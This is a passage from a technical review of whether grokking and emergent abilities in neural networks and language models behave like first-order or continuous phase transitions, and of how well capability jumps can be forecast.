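In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner designed their experiment to include the barrier and measured how long networks took to cross it. They used linear networks with two hidden layers, for which theory predicts first-order transitions as weight decay varies. The data contained two independent patterns, with strengths 0.9 and 0.8.

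Ersoy and Wiesner raised the weight decay to 0.361, where the network loses the weaker pattern, then lowered it to 0.32 and continued training. The network went about 5,500 epochs (passes through the training data) without the weaker pattern, then abruptly relearned it. Networks that started from random weights learned both patterns in about 10 epochs. A network that had been made to lose both patterns needed more than 10,000 epochs to recover them, in two stages.

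They attribute the escapes to the noise from training on random batches of examples. The effect of this noise increases with the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and decreases with the batch size. If noise carries the network over a barrier, the logarithm of the escape time should rise linearly with the batch size divided by the learning rate. Chemists use the same rule for reaction rates, with temperature in place of noise. The measured times fitted a straight line closely (R² = 0.991, where 1 is a perfect fit). The experiment used five learning rates with 50 runs each, but the batch size was always 64, so it tested only the effect of the learning rate.

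The chosen weight decay of 0.32 is also a problem. For a pattern of strength η, the theory implies that the minimum containing the pattern disappears at a weight decay of 3(η/4)^(4/3), and that at (η/2)^(4/3) its loss equals that of the minimum without the pattern. For η = 0.8, these values are about 0.35 and 0.29. At 0.32, the state the networks escaped to should therefore have a slightly higher loss than the one they left, yet Ersoy and Wiesner describe it as the global minimum. This doesn't affect the measured delays, but their interpretation as escapes from a metastable state needs checking.

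A second experiment avoided this problem by using a weight decay of only 0.0025. The network again started in a trapped state, but had only 25 training examples. Its test error stayed well above its training error for about 1,500 epochs, and then both fell sharply. This looks more like grokking, although the training error never reached zero because a linear network cannot memorise these noisy examples.

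The deliberate trapping experiment shows that a barrier can cause a long delay that ends abruptly. It doesn't show that ordinary networks face a barrier, because they start from random weights, and the networks in this experiment that started from random weights avoided the trap. Other results count against noise-driven escape as a general explanation. Zhang and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, which removes the noise from random batches, and their networks still grokked. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) finds that grokking time varies roughly as one over the square root of the learning rate. Halving the rate therefore multiplies the delay by only about 1.4, whereas the barrier formula predicts that the delay grows exponentially as the rate falls.

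A long delay can also occur after a barrier has disappeared, or without one. *Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) attached a simple clustering model to a network's internal representations during grokking. The state without clusters became unstable within about 40 training steps, but the network took thousands more to move visibly away from it. The instability was found in the clustering model, not in the network's own loss, so the result does not show whether the transition is first-order or continuous.

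### Renormalisation and replica overlaps

Physicists use the renormalisation group to calculate the exponents of continuous transitions. The method replaces groups of neighbouring spins with single averaged spins and tracks how the interactions between them change. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a network with 500 hidden neurons that learned addition modulo 97. Neurons have no positions, so the team first arranged them along a line, placing strongly interacting neurons close together, and then merged neighbours in pairs.

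The analysis treated training time as the counterpart of temperature and weight decay as the counterpart of an external field, with the sum of the squared weights as the order parameter. Renormalisation by merging gave five exponents, which agreed to within 1–10% with values measured directly from training runs. For example, the exponent for the order parameter was 0.50 by renormalisation and 0.55 by direct measurement.

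This agreement provides little evidence about the order of the transition, because the formulas assume that it is continuous. The calculation is also less reliable than one based equally on all 65 data points, because a handful of them determine most of the result. Chen and colleagues gave the central point a weight of 1, its nearest neighbours in time 0.21 and its nearest neighbours in weight decay 0.05. They also placed the transition at epoch 145, where test accuracy rose fastest, although the fluctuations in the order parameter peaked at epoch 118.

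The relative spread in grokking times narrowed as p increased, as expected in a phase transition. However, larger tasks also have more examples to average over, which could narrow the spread without a phase transition.

Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, applied a method from the study of spin glasses, which are magnets with random interactions. They trained 64 networks independently and measured how similar the weights were between pairs trained on the same data. A change in the distribution of these similarities during grokking could reveal a change in the number of distinct solutions. Because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, they first had to match neurons between networks. Their matching program reordered the weights but not the biases (the constants added to each neuron's input), which changed what the networks computed.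 Their preregistered test returned "undetermined", and the study provides no evidence either way about the transition.

In Opus and Lu's training records, none of 16 networks grokked within 40,000 epochs with 25% of the data, 11 of 16 did with 30%, and all 16 did with 40%. Opus and Lu used a different random selection of examples for each percentage, so the amount of data may not be the only cause of the differences. The 11 networks that grokked with 30% took about 29,000 to 38,000 epochs, so an experiment of 20,000 epochs would have found no grokking at that percentage.

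### Data, weight decay and time

These studies differ in what they vary and in what they measure.

| Study | What varies | Order parameter | Result on order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | Training fraction, task size | Concentration of variance in a few directions | Unresolved |
| Zhang and colleagues | Training loss, with the data fixed | Test accuracy | No barrier found |
| Ersoy and Wiesner | Starting state, learning rate | Number of patterns learned | First-order by design |
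| Chen and colleagues | Training time, weight decay | Sum of squared weights | Continuous by assumption |

Changing the data or the weight decay reshapes the landscape, whereas training moves the network across a fixed landscape. For example, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) measures time in each run from the moment of grokking and finds that a scaling exponent passes through 1 at about that moment. This result locates a change during training but does not show whether the landscape has one minimum or two.

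A true threshold in weight decay is hard to distinguish from a delay that grows as weight decay falls, because networks below some value will not grok before the experiment ends. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports that networks grokked after about 2,100 steps at a weight decay of 1 and 12,700 steps at 0.1, while none of ten grokked at 0.01. According to the paper's theory, the delay is roughly inversely proportional to weight decay, so networks at 0.01 might have needed more than 100,000 steps. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) puts the boundary for a small transformer at 0.0158, but ties this value to a fixed length of training, and longer training could lower it.

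Two studies of the same network and task could also reach different conclusions about the order of the transition, because the order can depend on which control parameter varies, as it does in a magnet. Bi and colleagues found that grokking at p = 113 occurs within a band in the plane of training fraction and weight decay. A study that varies the training fraction may cross the edge of this band at a different point from one that varies weight decay, and the order could differ between those points.

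A test for hysteresis would help distinguish a barrier from slow training. Researchers could take networks that already generalise, remove training data in steps, and compare the amount of data at which they stop generalising with the amount at which newly initialised networks start to generalise. A gap between the two amounts that closes with longer training would indicate slow dynamics, while a gap that persists would indicate a barrier. None of the transformer experiments described here included this test.

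## Language models and the forecasting of capability jumps

In a small network, researchers can vary one setting at a time and measure the weights directly. The evidence on large language models consists mostly of test scores, often from a handful of models with one training run each.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They collected cases in which scores stayed near chance until models reached a certain scale, then rose well above chance. OpenAI's GPT-3 models could barely do three-digit addition until they had 13 billion parameters (weights), and Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Google's PaLM scored above chance, but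 only at 540 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues called such a change a phase transition, meaning a dramatic change that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems. Physicists don't require a phase transition to be unpredictable, and they can often calculate where one will occur. The test scores also don't show whether the change was abrupt. There was no PaLM model between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, so the ability could have appeared suddenly or gradually anywhere in that range.

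Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) offered another explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer, so scores can rise sharply while the underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰, which is 0.1% at p = 0.5, 2.8% at p = 0.7 and 35% at p = 0.9. On a test of 100 questions, the improvement would be almost invisible until p passed 0.7, and would then look like a new ability.

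Wei and colleagues had raised the same concern themselves. They found that on six tasks, the loss improved in small models whose scores were still flat. But they noted that abilities also emerge on classification tasks, where a model does not have to get a long string of tokens right.

Continuous measures can mislead too. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) criticises a measure Schaeffer and colleagues used that compares an answer with the correct one digit by digit. If the correct sum is 21, the answers 22 and 11 get the same score, although 22 is much closer. A smooth curve on such a measure is weak evidence that the skill improved smoothly.

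### A threshold in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pre-training loss instead of size. Pre-training loss is a model's average error in predicting the text it trains on. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which used exam questions and maths word problems, models stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2.

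To check whether the scoring had created this threshold, they rescored the exam questions with two continuous measures. The probability that models gave to the correct option also began to rise only near the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, began to improve earlier. Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement need not reflect better answers, and a simple calculation supports them. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5. Spreading its confidence evenly would halve that score to 0.75 without making its answers any better.

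The threshold is decent evidence that scoring does not explain every emergent ability, but it does not show whether a transition is first-order or continuous. Scores climb gradually past the threshold, so the curve bends but does not jump. A continuous transition, a crossover, or even a first-order transition could produce this bend. A first-order transition could do so because the loss behaves like energy, and the average density of boiling water changes smoothly as the water absorbs energy.

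The curves for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters also lie on top of one another. The bend does not visibly sharpen over this twentyfold range, which slightly favours a crossover if parameter count is the right measure of system size. However, Du and colleagues did not test for sharpening, and a larger network may not count as a larger version of the same system.

### Two groups of outcomes

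Each training run starts from a random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many models that differed only in their seeds for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the outcomes fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The most common outcome jumped from failure to success at a certain size, but the share of successful runs rose much more gradually. Someone who trained one model per size could see either a jump or a smooth trend, depending on the seeds.

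The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on the loss. They also appeared in a real language model, Qwen2.5 with 500 million parameters. Zhao and colleagues reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values 80 times and retrained it on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With 5% exam questions, most retrained models scored near zero. With 10%, some scored near zero and others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all reached about that level. The split mostly reflects whether a model had relearned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so it is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

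These results partly resemble the coexistence of two phases. Two distinct outcomes occur at the same setting, and their shares shift as the setting changes, much as the share of specialised neurons grows in the mixed phase that Rubin and colleagues describe. But those neurons affect one another through the network's error, whereas separate training runs do not interact. The runs may end up in different states because they started from different weights, even if one state has a much lower loss.

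A continuous transition can also produce two groups, so finding two groups does not prove that a transition is first-order. Iron that cools through its continuous transition, for example, ends up magnetised in one of two directions. Zhao and colleagues found a slightly similar pattern in another experiment, where they trained models to turn statements into questions using examples that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. Models with three layers formed a single group that scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different answers. With six layers, the group had split in two, with most models scoring 100% and some scoring 0%. In the addition task, by contrast, a successful group appeared well away from the failing one, which is more like a first-order transition. However, layers come in whole numbers, so the experiments could have missed a gradual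 separation between one depth and the next.

Seeds also affect when an ability appears during training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). They tested five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. On a task that required repeating an earlier sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all 20 models with 160 million or 410 million parameters did. Larger models also succeeded earlier on average.

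The probability of the correct token typically jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, just as useful attention patterns appeared. Baherwani and colleagues took the 16 attention heads with the largest effect and copied their patterns from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the rest of the network needed little further change. But most checkpoints were 1,000 training steps apart, so the change could have been smooth on a finer scale.

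### Percolation and the size of the task

Lubana and colleagues derived a prediction from a continuous transition. They trained a transformer on an artificial language with 900 entities, such as "man" or "telephone", and 18,000 properties, such as "tall". The entities and properties belong to ten classes, and an entity can have only properties from its own class. The training sentences contain only some of the valid pairs, so the model has to infer the rest.

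Suppose we draw a link between an entity and a property whenever they appear together in a sentence. If "man" and "lawyer" share a property, a learner can guess that other properties of "man" also suit "lawyer". With few links, the graph consists of small separate clusters, so such guesses apply to only a few entities. Once the number of links passes a threshold, a single cluster connects a large share of the graph. Physicists call this percolation, and it is a continuous transition because the largest cluster's share of the graph grows from zero in proportion to the distance past the threshold.

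The threshold number of links is about √(E × K), where E is the number of entities and K the number of properties. With four times as many properties, the ability to match entities with new properties should therefore appear after twice as much training. When Lubana and colleagues divided the training time in their experiments by √K, the points where this ability began to improve lined up, as predicted.

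The formula failed on a related task, in which the model had to put scrambled words into order. There the onset grew as K^1.5, so four times as many properties required eight times as much training. When the researchers doubled the number of entities, the exponent rose to nearly 2. They have no explanation for either exponent.

This is good evidence that a simple theory can predict how an onset moves as a task grows. It is weaker evidence that the network's transition is continuous, because a crossover could shift in the same way. The prediction also depended on knowing the structure of the language, which the researchers designed.

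### A small language model

Hong and Hong looked for a transition during the training of a single small model. They trained the 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds and up to 600 epochs. They sampled text throughout training and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training corpus. Between epochs 230 and 250, the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters and several other statistics changed sharply, while the loss fell smoothly.

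Hong and Hong's main statistic is less informative than it looks. They divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. A ratio of 1 indicates rare, independent events, and they interpret a lower ratio as a sign of order. But if each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the ratio is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As q rises, the first ratio falls from 1 and the second rises towards 1. Hong and Hong report this overall pattern, but a model that spells better would produce it without a phase transition. Better spelling alone does not explain the brief reversal they saw near epoch 240.

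Hong and Hong also argue that the transition looks first-order, because the variety of misspelled words peaked just before spelling improved, as if the model had to climb a barrier. A simpler explanation is that the model had begun to attempt longer words, which can be misspelled in more ways. If the model had climbed a barrier in the loss, the loss should also have risen, as it did in Ziyin and Ueda's deeper linear networks, but it did not. The experiment shows that spelling improved quickly, but it cannot distinguish a transition from a crossover because it used only one model size. Hong and Hong leave finite-size scaling and the order of the transition to future work.

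### From order to foresight

Lavie and colleagues argue that the order of a transition determines whether people can predict it. They write that the onset of copying at the first-order transition in their softmax model is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". Growing fluctuations, by contrast, give warning of a continuous transition. If they are right, some abilities will appear without warning however closely people monitor a model.

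Lavie and colleagues' theory offers a way to forecast the jump besides monitoring. It gives a formula for the amount of data at which the jump occurs, which grows roughly as L(ln L)² for sequences of L tokens. For the settings of their main experiment, with the weight scales set to 1, the formula gives about 250 training sequences, while the jump occurs near 300. They suggest that such formulas could become a basis for scaling laws, which predict a model's behaviour from its size and data. An abrupt jump can therefore be predictable to someone who understands the task well enough.

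First-order transitions can also give warnings. A system with little noise can stay in the old valley until that valley flattens and disappears. Just before the system jumps, its fluctuations grow and it recovers more slowly from disturbances, as it would near a continuous transition. With more noise, the system may jump earlier, but a few of its parts may reach the new state before the rest. The outlying weights that Rubin and colleagues suggest watching for before grokking are a warning of this kind, but it weakens in larger systems.

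The fluctuations before a continuous transition help only an observer who measures the right order parameter. Near iron's critical temperature, someone who tracked only its density could easily miss the large fluctuations in its magnetisation. In language models, the right quantity is often clear only afterwards. Baherwani and colleagues identified the important attention heads from the checkpoint after the jump. In the Qwen experiments, the ordinary training loss formed a single smooth group across seeds, while the loss on exam questions formed several groups.

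Measuring fluctuations across runs also takes a lot of compute. Bi and colleagues used 50 runs for each setting in their study of grokking, which is feasible for a two-layer transformer but not for a frontier model. A developer could instead measure fluctuations over time within one run, but would have to separate them from the ordinary changes that learning produces.

The argument therefore holds in a narrow form. If a first-order jump happens while the old valley is still steep, and nobody has a theory of the task, measurements of the typical state may give little warning. Knowing the order of the transition could then help an observer choose what to monitor, but it would not be enough to predict when the jump will come.

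### Forecasting without knowing the order

The best forecast of an abrupt change in language models makes no reference to order. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) studied when induction heads form. They varied the batch size B (the number of sequences in each training update) and the context size C (the number of tokens in each sequence), and fitted the formula

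N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38,

where N is the number of training tokens at which induction heads begin to form. For B = 16 and C = 1,024, the formula gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. Doubling the batch size raises the number of tokens by 55% but lowers the number of updates by 23%.

Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. This seems to conflict with the Pythia results, in which larger models learned repetition earlier. The conflict may be explained by the two studies measuring different events. Aoyama and colleagues recorded when the attention pattern started to form, whereas Baherwani and colleagues recorded when the correct token became the model's top prediction.

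The formula predicts when induction heads form but not whether they will. They never formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, probably because pairs of words rarely repeat in such short passages. Researchers also fitted the formula to a single well-studied mechanism, and they already knew what to measure.

Forecasts of test scores are much less reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved predictably as the pre-training loss fell. Some of the remaining tasks showed abrupt breakthroughs, but on others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were too noisy to predict, or showed no trend. Knowing the order of a phase transition would not obviously help with these other tasks.

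Scores on the same task can also follow different trends in different experiments. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, they followed a clean trend in one set of models and rose and fell in another. Lourie and colleagues point to details such as the number of answer choices. Their results limit how far one can generalise from the threshold that Du and colleagues found, since Du's models all used the same training data and similar architectures. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) also warn that the link between pre-training loss and ability can fail when a test differs from the training data.

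### The jump on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that, at launch, humans could solve all of the test's environments and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and a verified 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

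The best score on the standard set-up therefore rose from under 1% to more than 70% in about eight months, but nobody can classify this gain as first-order or continuous. The models tested in March and November may differ in size, data, architecture and training methods at once, so there is no single control parameter. Release date cannot serve as one, because it only labels different systems. There are also no repeated runs to check for two groups of results, and no series of otherwise identical models to check whether the change sharpens with size.

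The score may also make the change look more abrupt than it is. On a hypothetical test that requires 50 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time would succeed in 0.5% of attempts, and one at 99.3% would succeed in 70%. To study whether such a jump is first-order or continuous, a developer would have to train a family of models with the same method, vary one setting, repeat each run with several seeds, and measure progress on the individual steps.
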